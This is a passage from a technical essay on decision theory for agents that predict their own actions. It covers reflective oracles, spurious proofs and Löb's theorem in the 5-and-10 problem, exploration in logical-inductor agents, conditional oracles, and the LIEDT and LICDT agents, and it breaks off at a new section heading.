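Game theorists usually keep the jump but allow the response to a belief to be a set of probabilities. At $p = 3/4$ both actions are equally good, so any mixture of them is a best response, and $B(3/4)$ becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains 3/4. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to set-valued responses. It applies if the response to each belief is a non-empty set without gaps and if, whenever a sequence of beliefs and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limiting response is a best response to the limiting belief. John Nash used the theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies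 from which no player gains by deviating alone.

Kakutani's conditions can fail if the payoffs themselves jump. Suppose action 2 always pays 0.5, and action 1 pays 1 if $p$ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The agent should take action 1 for certain when $p$ is below 1/2 and action 2 for certain otherwise, so no belief is exactly self-consistent, even a mixed one. An inductor still works here because the agent is slightly unsure of its own price. The agent takes action 1 exactly when that price is below 1/2, so the price tends to 1/2 and stays very close to it, on one side or the other.

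### Reflective oracles

Another line of work makes self-prediction exact but uncomputable. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would always produce a match and the second would always avoid one, which is impossible. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops, does not solve this problem, because it lets a machine predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that have the same oracle.

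Their solution is an oracle for questions about machines that call the same oracle. The machines may also toss coins. A query consists of a machine $M$, which must eventually stop and return 0 or 1, and a rational number $t$. It asks whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $t$. The oracle $O$ is reflective if, for every such query,

$$P(M^O = 1) > t \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,t) = 1) = 1$$
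$$P(M^O = 1) < t \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,t) = 0) = 1$$

where $M^O$ is what $M$ returns when it runs with this oracle. If the probability is exactly $t$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This last clause removes the liar paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If its probability of returning 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and the machine would return 0 every time. If it were below 1/2, the machine would return 1 every time. So the probability must be 1/2, and the oracle answers 1 half the time. With a threshold of 3/4, the same machine behaves like the thief, returning 1 with probability 3/4, and the oracle answers 1 a quarter of the time.

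To build an agent, Fallenstein and colleagues use a program $W(a)$ that simulates the world with the agent's output replaced by $a$, which makes the agent a causal decision theorist. For two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1, they define a machine $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about $E$ with threshold 1/2 and takes the action that matches the answer. For instance, if action 0 gives utility 1 and action 1 gives 0.75, $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0.

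The simulated world may contain other agents that make such queries too. Simulating them all directly could go on forever, but here each agent calls the oracle once and stops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, for example, each player's query is exactly at the threshold, and the oracle's random answers supply the mixed strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists, but the proof does not provide a way to compute it. For a finite set of queries that refer only to one another and call the oracle a limited number of times, they construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

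An inductor is approximate and slow to learn compared with a reflective oracle, but a program can run it. At the threshold, the oracle answers randomly, whereas the inductor is deterministic but can't predict its own price exactly. In *Reflective Oracles*, the world program specifies what would happen if the agent acted differently. An agent with an inductor has to get this from conditional probabilities or some other rule.

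Later work narrows the gap in computability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. It also finds that players eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each initially assigns some probability to the others' actual strategies. However, all players must use the same oracle, an assumption the paper acknowledges is hard to justify. The rock-paper-scissors example above has the same weakness, since real opponents rarely share an inductor.

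### When several beliefs would come true

The thief had only one self-consistent belief, but other problems can have several. Suppose action 1 has utility $3p$ and action 2 has utility $1-p$, so each action's utility rises with the probability the agent assigns to taking it. The utilities are equal when $3p = 1 - p$, which makes $p = 1/4$ self-consistent, but $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ are self-consistent too.

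| Belief | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | What the agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $p = 1/4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $p = 1$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At $p = 0.3$, action 1 yields 0.9 and action 2 yields 0.7, so the agent takes action 1 and its belief rises towards 1. At $p = 0.2$, the payoffs are 0.6 and 0.8, so it takes action 2 and its belief falls towards 0. An agent might balance at 1/4, but any lasting deviation above or below that value reinforces itself. Whether the belief approaches 0 or 1 depends on the agent's early beliefs, which the inductor's theorems don't constrain.

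An agent at $p = 0$ earns 1 a day when it could earn 3, even though it predicts its action correctly and chooses the action that pays more given that prediction. Action 1 would pay nothing on a day when the agent expects to take action 2. Trying action 1 occasionally does not help much. If the agent does so on 1% of days and knows it, then $p$ is about 0.01, and action 1 pays 0.03 on those days, compared with 0.99 for action 2.

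People can get stuck in the same way. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of someone who does not believe she can improve herself and so gets steadily worse, which confirms her belief. It suggests that the real decision is which self-consistent belief to adopt, and that one should adopt the most useful. A program can apply this rule by discarding every belief that would be false if the agent held it, then choosing from the rest by expected utility. Here the rule selects $p = 1$, and the agent earns 3. For the thief it selects 3/4, the only candidate. The thief would profit more by believing 1/2, but the rule excludes that belief because the thief would then take action 1 for certain, making the belief false.

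If the thief's action were a random draw that produced action 1 with probability $p$, whatever the payoffs, every belief would be accurate. The rule would then select 1/2, and the thief would earn 1 a day instead of 0.75. For such an agent, choosing a belief is the same as choosing an action. The program in the earlier examples has less freedom because it forms a belief first and then maximises.

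Both kinds of agent need to learn what would follow from beliefs they do not hold, which is difficult. Suppose an agent at $p = 0$ has two hypotheses about itself. The correct one is that it would take action 1 if it expected to, and the false one is that it will take action 2 whatever it expects. Both imply action 2 at $p = 0$, so observing that action favours neither, and the agent can remain there forever without any evidence against the false hypothesis. If its belief somehow reached 0.9, it would take action 1, and the false hypothesis would start to lose credibility. An agent can learn about a self-consistent belief that attracts nearby beliefs once its own belief is close enough. It has much more trouble with one that repels them, such as $p = 1/4$, because holding a belief just beside it leads to behaviour that pushes the agent's belief further away. Whether a belief attracts or repels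 need not depend on how well the agent does by holding it.

Reflective oracles leave the choice open too. Each equilibrium has an oracle that produces it, and nothing in the definition favours the better ones.

### The case against predicting one's own choice

All of this assumes that an agent can assign a probability to an act while still deciding whether to perform it, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the denial. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

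The strong thesis would spread well beyond the agent's own acts. If an event $E$ is more likely given an act $A$ than without it, the laws of probability fix

$$P(A) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}{P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. An agent that assigns probability 0.745 to the box being full is then committed to assigning probability (0.745 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01) = 0.75 to one-boxing. It can avoid assigning any probability to one-boxing only if it also assigns none to the box being full. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), adds that the agent would have to lose its probabilities when it starts to deliberate and regain them when it stops, although it has learned nothing that would justify either change.

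Spohn's main argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a person's probability for an event shows in the odds at which she will bet on it. Rabinowicz gives the example of an agent who prefers act B to act A by 4 units. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A would bring her a net gain of 5, so she should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but a net gain of only 2, so she should decline it and do B. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so no odds express her probability for A.

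Rabinowicz objects that this argument works only if the agent is certain that she will do A once she has taken the bet. He then repairs it by requiring only that the offer of a bet make her think A more likely, because the bet then changes the probability it was supposed to measure. He accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting odds for her present options, but concludes that probabilities are not always betting odds. Hájek agrees and gives an example. He is nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less certain if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he would lie awake worrying.

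Levi treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Suppose A is better than B. Doing A and paying 1 for a bet that returns 1 if she does A is no worse for the agent than doing A alone. So she should be willing to take the bet, and her probability for A, if she has one, must be 1. Then B has probability 0 and, on Levi's view, is no longer an option for her. Her only options would be the rational ones, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

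Rabinowicz compares the agent to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate without swerving. Similarly, an agent who doubts that she will do A may accept a bet on A together with doing A, but refuse the bet alone. Hájek's reply, which is closer to a program's situation, is that an agent may be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out. A logical inductor represents this kind of uncertainty. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi replied to Rabinowicz that his own argument depends on requiring the principles of choice to rule something out. He does not claim that an agent who gives up this requirement is incoherent.

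Spohn also argues that probabilities for acts have no use, because a decision maker takes the act she likes best, however likely it is. James Joyce partly agrees, and in a reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) he calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". But he sees no need to ban these probabilities, because an act's probability does not enter the calculation of its expected utility. The thief is a harder case for Spohn because its payoffs depend on $p$, which the guard reads. It has to know $p$ to know what each house is worth. Rabinowicz makes the same point with a story in which Death waits in whichever city a traveller is predicted to visit. The more the traveller leans towards one city, the more reason he has to go to the other. Hájek cites theories by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius that treat deliberation as repeated revision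 of the agent's probabilities for its acts. In Arntzenius's version, a "mixed decision" consists of the probabilities at which the revision stops.

Liu and Price consider much of the dispute verbal. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that the strong thesis holds if betting behaviour defines probability, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. They also find that Joyce holds much the same view as his opponents in different words.

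The betting arguments apply only if the agent's winnings count towards the utility it maximises. This is true even for an agent that uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities are prices at which it buys and sells. The traders inside the inductor affect the agent's choice only through these prices, and the agent gains nothing when one of them is right. Rabinowicz considers bets that an agent forgets as soon as she has made them, but notes that she has no time to forget a bet on an act she is choosing at that very moment. A programmer can get the same effect as forgetting by leaving the winnings out of the utility function.

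The objection is serious if the winnings do count. Suppose the thief holds a bet that adds $k$ to its utility when it takes action 1. Its payoffs are now equal when $3(1-p) + k = p$, so the resting point is $(3 + k)/4$. A bet with $k = 1$ moves the resting point from 0.75 to 1, which changes the belief the bet was meant to measure. A bet with $k = 0.04$ moves it only to 0.76, so small bets still measure the thief's belief fairly well.

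The weak thesis matters more for a program, whether or not the program profits from its bets. In the example with three self-consistent beliefs, an agent at $p = 0$ is certain that it will not take action 1, so EDT has no usable conditional probability for evaluating that action.

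## Exploration and the actions an agent does not take

An agent has to choose between a 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note, and it cares only about the money. This is the 5-and-10 problem, and the right choice is obviously the 10. But suppose the agent is certain that it takes the 5. It then gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, so the EDT formula for any outcome $o$ of taking the 10 becomes

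$$P(o \mid 10) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } 10)}{P(10)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The laws of probability allow the agent to believe anything about this case. If it believes that taking the 10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the 5, and its certainty that it would take the 5 is correct.

A person who knows that she will take the 10 may have strange beliefs about taking the 5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs are harmless because she still ranks the 5 lower. A false belief about the better action is worse, because it stops the agent from taking the action that would correct it.

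A logical inductor can get stuck in the same way. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes whichever note has the higher expected utility conditional on taking it. A single trader holds most of the wealth in the agent's market and bets using conditional contracts. To bet on $\varphi$ conditional on $\psi$ at price $c$, the trader buys one share of $\varphi \wedge \psi$ and sells $c$ shares of $\psi$. If $\psi$ is false, the contract lapses because none of the shares pays anything. If $\psi$ is true, the trader gains $1 - c$ when $\varphi$ is true and loses $c$ when it is false.

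With enough of these contracts, the trader can hold the expected utility of taking the 10 below 5 while pricing the 5 correctly, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 lapse, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Nobody can profit by betting against it, because those bets lapse too. The market therefore still counts as a logical inductor, although the agent takes the wrong note every day.

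### A proof that makes itself true

The problem first arose for agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Let $A$ be the agent's output and $U$ the amount it receives, which is simply the value of the note it takes. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time searching for a proof, in Peano arithmetic, of a sentence of the form

$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

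with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect the search to fail, because the 10 pays more. However, the arrow stands for logical implication, which holds whenever its first part is false. If the agent in fact takes the 5, then "$A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0$" is true, and so is "$A = 10 \rightarrow U = 1{,}000{,}000$".

Because of a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955, this oddity leads to a failure. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "Peano arithmetic proves $\varphi$". Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then it proves $\varphi$. In other words, Peano arithmetic can prove that a sentence follows from its own provability only if it can prove the sentence anyway.

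The proof of the theorem uses Gödel's diagonal lemma to construct a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Assume that the theory proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and suppose that $\psi$ is provable. The theory then proves "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". The proof of $\psi$ can be checked within the theory, so the theory also proves that $\psi$ is provable. Hence it proves $\varphi$, and by the assumption $\varphi$ is true. This reasoning can be carried out inside the theory, so the theory proves "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $\psi$ is provable, and therefore $\varphi$ is too.

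Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose $\varphi$ has a proof that the agent's search can reach. The agent then finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$ and takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of $\varphi$ is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is vacuously true. Peano arithmetic can formalize this argument from the source code of the two programs, so it proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $\varphi$. An agent with a long enough search therefore finds such a proof and takes the 5.

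Such proofs are called spurious proofs. They contain no logical error, and more thinking time makes the agent more likely to find one. The agent takes the 5 only because of how its program uses proofs. If the program had looked for a proof that the 10 was better and taken the 5 by default, the same argument would have made it take the 10, again because of a spurious proof.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate module. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.) The module passes on only valid proofs, but it can make the agent take the worse action by looking for one particular spurious proof. Searching for the shortest proof first doesn't reliably prevent this. If the universe runs a long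 computation before paying out the 10, a non-spurious proof has to follow that computation, whereas the spurious proof can skip it and stay about the same length.

The argument depends on what the agent knows about its own search. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that try possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. He showed that, with two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when that action's true utility and the first value tried for it both exceed the first value tried for the better action. For example, an agent that first tries 5 for the 5-dollar note and 0 for the 10-dollar note takes the 5, but an agent that first tries 10 for both takes the 10.

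### Doing whatever one can prove one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds it into an agent with three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action $a$, find a utility $u$ such that the system proves $A = a \rightarrow U = u$.
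3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

The first step is often called the chicken rule, because the agent "plays chicken with the universe". Slepnev gives the agent an oracle that reports whether a proof exists, so the agent's proof searches always end.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the system can prove from the universe's code alone that taking the 10 yields 10. Suppose it also proved that taking the 10 yields 0. These two results imply that the agent does not take the 10, so the system would prove that too. By the first step, the agent would then take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it has no such spurious proof. The agent finds that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, so it takes the 10.

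The agent never has to carry out the threat in the first step. An outsider who assumes that the system is sound can still work out that the agent takes the 10, but the system itself cannot, because it cannot prove its own soundness.

Benson-Tilsen found that, for his class of agents, the only search order that guarantees the best action starts with the highest possible utility for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it does not take an action, it could prove that the action has the highest utility, and would have a reason to take it.

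He was not fully satisfied with the rule. It makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also works poorly with probabilities. An agent that takes any action to which it assigns a probability of exactly zero may end up assigning that action an infinitesimal probability instead, at least in the framework of Christiano and his co-authors, where an agent cannot be sure of its exact probabilities.

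An agent can have some doubt about what it will do and still misjudge the action it rarely takes. For example, suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably do badly, so the robot's expected utility conditional on going right is well defined but low. It therefore keeps going left, even if the right path is better for a robot in working order. The agent needs evidence from cases in which it took the other action while working properly.

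### Exploration sentences

An agent can get this evidence by exploring, which means taking each action with some small minimum frequency. It must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration days as a separate case, and it would learn nothing from them about other days.

The self-referential price sentences of the logical inductor meet this need. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and let

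$$S_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(S_n) < \varepsilon.$$

On day $n$ the agent computes the inductor's prices and explores if the price of $S_n$ is below $\varepsilon$. The sentence $S_n$ is $\chi_n$ with $\varepsilon$ in place of 1/3, so its price tends to $\varepsilon$ for the same reason.

No efficient method can predict exploration much better than assigning it probability $\varepsilon$ every day. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.02, and suppose a trader could pick out an endless series of days on which the agent explores 5% of the time. The trader would pay about 0.02 for each share and receive 0.05 on average. Its total profit would grow without limit, by about 0.03 per share, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

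On an exploration day, the agent takes the action it considers least likely conditional on exploring. With $k$ actions, these conditional probabilities sum to about 1. If the agent took some action on less than $1/k$ of its exploration days, traders would push that action's conditional price down until it was the lowest, and the agent would then take it. The agent therefore takes each action on about $1/k$ of exploration days, and on at least a fraction $\varepsilon/k$ of all days. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and two notes, it takes each note on at least 1% of days.

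This is enough to ruin the wealthy trader. If the payoffs are divided by 10, the notes are worth 0.5 and 1. To keep the agent from choosing the 10, the trader has to sell, for 0.5 or less, contracts that pay 1 whenever the agent takes it. If the trader starts with 1,000 and sells one such contract a day, it loses at least 0.5 on each day the agent takes the 10, so its money lasts for at most 2,000 of those days, or about 200,000 days in all. *Two Major Obstacles* concludes that an agent that explores this way eventually takes the 10 on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of days.

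A variant needs no separate sentence. The agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below a floor, say 0.01, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the price of "the agent takes the 5" stayed below 0.01, the agent would take the 5 every day and buyers would push the price up. The price therefore settles near 0.01, and the agent takes the 5 on about 1% of days. This is the chicken rule with strong belief in place of proof, but here the agent sometimes has to take the action it strongly believed it would not take.

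### The cost of exploring

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the agent never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, lets the rate of exploration fall towards zero. The rate must not fall too fast. If the agent explores with probability $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, the expected number of explorations over all time is 1, and a rich trader can afford the losses. A rate of $1/n$ also tends to zero, but the expected number of explorations is infinite, so the trader eventually runs out of money.

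But a trader could interfere only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and these add up to just 1. The agent would then do badly on those days forever. To prevent this, the agent gives every efficiently computable set of days $X$ a positive weight $p(X)$, with weights that sum to 1. On day $n$ it explores with probability

$$\sum_{X \ni n} \frac{p(X)}{k_X(n)},$$

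where $k_X(n)$ is the position of day $n$ in $X$. The total still tends to zero, but along any single set $X$ it is at least $p(X)\,(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, which is infinite. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* adds that an inductor may fail to keep to these rates if it learns only much later whether the agent explored, because a trader that bets against exploration could build up unlimited debts in the meantime. The scheme needs at least some regular series of days with prompt feedback.

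Rare exploration also makes conditional estimates less reliable. *Musings on Exploration* points out that conditioning divides by the probability of the condition, so it magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 if the agent takes the action 1% of the time, and 1 if it does so 0.1% of the time.

An action can also have different consequences when the agent takes it as an exploration step. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft but would never hire an applicant whose policy is to steal. If the applicant learns about theft only from exploration, she will conclude that stealing is profitable. LIEDT and LICDT, the two standard agents built on a logical inductor, differ in whether they condition on the action alone or on taking it as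 an exploration step. In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment penalises exploration itself.

### Conditionals as limits

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* removes exploration from the agent's behaviour but keeps it in the definition of its beliefs. She starts by observing that the bad solution to the 5-and-10 problem is extremely unstable, because an agent that gives any probability above zero to taking the 10 has perfectly accurate conditional expectations and so prefers the 10.

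Fallenstein and colleagues do not use this instability in their reflective oracles. If an agent used one of these oracles to compare conditional probabilities, the oracle could give any answer about an event of probability zero, so the agent would always take the 10 with some oracles and always take the 5 with others.

Taylor considers a finite set of machines that may toss coins and query an oracle about one another, and that always stop and return 0 or 1. A conditional oracle $O$ takes four machines and answers whether the first is more likely to return 1, given that the second does, than the third is, given that the fourth does. The agent may be uncertain which oracle it has, so let $Q$ be a probability distribution over conditional oracles. One distribution $Q$ *weakly leads to* another, $Q'$, if $Q'$ gives the right answers about machines that use an oracle drawn from $Q$:

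$$P_Q(m_1 \wedge n_1)\,P_Q(n_2) > P_Q(m_2 \wedge n_2)\,P_Q(n_1) \;\Rightarrow\; P_{Q'}\big(O(m_1,n_1,m_2,n_2) = 1\big) = 1,$$

and likewise with "<" and the answer 0. Here $m_1$ stands for "machine $m_1$ returns 1", and so on. This is the comparison of $P(m_1 \mid n_1)$ with $P(m_2 \mid n_2)$, multiplied out to avoid division by zero. If $n_1$ or $n_2$ has probability zero, both sides are zero and any answer is allowed.

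Taylor constrains these remaining answers using *fully mixed* distributions, which give every possible oracle positive probability. Suppose a sequence of fully mixed distributions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ converges to $Q$, each $Q_i$ weakly leads to some $Q'_i$, and the $Q'_i$ converge to $Q'$. Then $Q$ *leads to* $Q'$, and also to any weighted average of distributions reached this way. A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

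Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists. Blending a little of a fully mixed distribution into any $Q$ makes it fully mixed, and the answers have at least one limit as the blended amount shrinks to zero, so every $Q$ leads to at least one result. The averaging makes the set of results for each $Q$ convex, and limits of pairs of a $Q$ and its result also satisfy the definition. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies and gives a distribution that leads to itself.

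In the 5-and-10 problem, let utility be 1 for taking the 10 and 0 for taking the 5. The agent asks the oracle which action makes utility 1 more likely, and takes the action the oracle names. Under any fully mixed distribution, both answers have positive probability, so the agent sometimes takes each note. The conditional probability of utility 1 is then exactly 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5. The correct answer is therefore "the 10" for every distribution in the sequence, and so also in the limit. Under every reflective distribution, the agent takes the 10 with probability 1 and never explores.

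Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only those equilibria that still make sense when players have a vanishing chance of making a mistake. Her method has a flaw when one decision follows another, because the mistakes can be correlated. Suppose a first agent either stops, for a utility of 0, or passes control to a second agent, which chooses between utilities of 1/2 and 1. Both want the same thing, and the best result is plainly 1. But consider this fully mixed distribution over what the two programs would do:

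| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | takes 1/2 | 0.989 | 0.5 |
| passes | takes 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| stops | takes 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| stops | takes 1/2 | 0.001 | 0 |

Conditional on the second agent taking 1, the first has usually stopped, so the second's expected utility is 0.001/0.010 = 0.1. Conditional on the second taking 1/2, its expected utility is about 0.5, so it takes 1/2. The first agent expects about 0.5 from passing and 0 from stopping, so it passes. These choices stay the same if the last three probabilities shrink to zero in proportion. In the limit, the first agent certainly passes and the second certainly takes 1/2. The threat that the first agent will stop still deters the second from taking 1, even though stopping has probability zero.

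Taylor noticed this after publishing the result and called it a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games in which all players share a payoff. In a single choice among three or more actions, the problem arises because her construction splits the choice into a chain of two-way decisions, and an oracle that could give more than two answers would avoid it. The method guarantees that the agent has a conditional expectation for every action, but the other agents may not behave sensibly in the rare cases that define that expectation. It is also an open question whether the approach can work with a logical inductor.

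### The scary door

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent knows what each note is worth, so reasoning alone should be enough. In other problems, it can find out what an action does only by trying it. Suppose an agent thinks that doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. It can learn little about whether the monsters exist without opening such a door. If they don't exist, opening these doors would sometimes be useful.

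An agent that explores will open one sooner or later. If it opens each door it meets with an independent probability of 1%, it is more likely than not to have opened one by the 69th. Letting the rate fall does not help. With a rate of $1/n$ from day 2 onwards, the chance that the agent has not yet explored by day $N$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \dots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N},$$

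which tends to zero. With a rate of $2^{-n}$ from day 1, the agent has about a 29% chance of never exploring at all, but then a rich trader can mislead it forever. The infinite sum that defeats such traders also makes it certain that the agent opens a door. If the agent refuses to explore, it is safe from the monsters but may never learn that the doors are harmless.

With a conditional oracle, an agent can reliably take the 10 and leave the doors shut. This would be impossible if every belief about an untaken action had to come from exploration. However, the agent does not learn from the oracle whether leaving the doors shut is a mistake.

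*Musings on Exploration* argues that compulsory exploration is ruled out in practice because some actions are irreversible traps, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when already near the ground. It recommends that an agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Suppose opening a harmless door is worth 1, the agent will meet 500 doors, and the universe is worth 1,000,000. If the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the doors hiding monsters that would destroy the universe, opening them has an expected gain of about 500 and an expected loss of 1,000, so it keeps them shut. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 100, so it opens them.

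A reply to that post defends exploration by arguing that an agent can learn mostly from simpler versions of itself, so few agents ever take the risk. But the standard agents built on a logical inductor never stop exploring, whatever they have learned from others. They also score each day's utility separately, so they cannot represent an action that ruins every later day. *Musings on Exploration* says that most real traps probably leave evidence elsewhere, as when small nuclear tests show what a full arsenal would do, and suggests that an agent defer to a human while it learns to recognise traps. The scary door cannot be tested on a smaller scale, so whether the agent opens it depends entirely on the probability the agent started with.

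## Two agents built on a logical inductor

Exploration gives an agent a usable conditional probability for every action, so EDT can run as a program. The simplest such program is LIEDT (logical-inductor evidential decision theory), and LICDT is its causal counterpart. Neither behaves as its name suggests. LIEDT takes both boxes in one version of Newcomb's problem, and LICDT pays a blackmailer whom a causal decision theorist would refuse.

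### How the agents choose

Each agent faces a series of decisions, one a day. Write $A_n$ for its action on day $n$ and $U_n$ for the utility it receives. The exploration sentence $S_n$ amounts to "my price today is below $\varepsilon$". Both agents follow the same routine:

1. Add everything observed so far to the list of proved sentences, and compute the day's prices.
2. If the price of $S_n$ is below $\varepsilon$, explore: take the action $a$ with the lowest $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$.
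3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest score.

They differ only in the score, where LICDT also conditions on exploring:

$$\text{LIEDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a) \qquad\qquad \text{LICDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \wedge S_n)$$

The conditional expectation applies the inductor's formula for expected values to conditional prices. For a utility between 0 and 1, *logical inductor lemmas* writes it as

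$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\text{"}A_n = a\text{"} \wedge \text{"}U_n > i/n\text{"})}{\mathbb{P}_n(\text{"}A_n = a\text{"})},\ 1\right).$$

Exploration keeps the denominator positive, but a small denominator magnifies pricing errors. With $k$ actions, LICDT divides by about $\varepsilon/k$ for every action. LIEDT also divides by about $\varepsilon/k$ for an action it takes only when exploring, but it divides by a number close to 1 for its usual action.

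Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes another way to score actions. Traders receive a candidate action as an input before they bet, so the market has a separate set of prices for each candidate. The agent takes the action whose prices give the highest expected utility, and it never has to divide by the probability of an action. But the market rewards traders only for their predictions about the action the agent took, so their predictions about the other actions are never tested. Benson-Tilsen expects the design to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, which are false beliefs about untaken actions like those in the 5-and-10 problem.

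### Exploration as an experiment

LICDT's extra condition imitates a randomised trial. Exploration is pseudorandom, so it should separate an action from its usual causes, as the experimenter's payment did in the trial of substance Y. An action the agent takes while exploring should then give no evidence about anything settled beforehand. LICDT should therefore ignore the correlations that lead EDT to one-box and to cooperate with a copy.

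LIEDT turns out to ignore many of them too. Its score is an average of two cases:

$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid a) = P(S \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid a \wedge S) + P(\text{not } S \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid a \wedge \text{not } S).$$

If LIEDT takes an action only when it explores, then $P(S \mid a)$ is 1 and it gives that action the same score as LICDT does. For its usual action, the scores differ only if the action yields a different utility when the agent takes it deliberately than when it explores.

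For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, both players usually cooperate, each defects on 1% of days while exploring, and they explore on different days. The copy cooperates 99% of the time whatever the agent does. Cooperating therefore yields 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and defecting yields 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × 1 = 10.9. LIEDT and LICDT both see these figures and come to prefer defection. If the copy instead explores on the same days and in the same way, it always makes the same move as the agent. Cooperating then yields 10 and defecting yields 1, so both LIEDT and LICDT cooperate.

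### A predictor that uses the agent's own inductor

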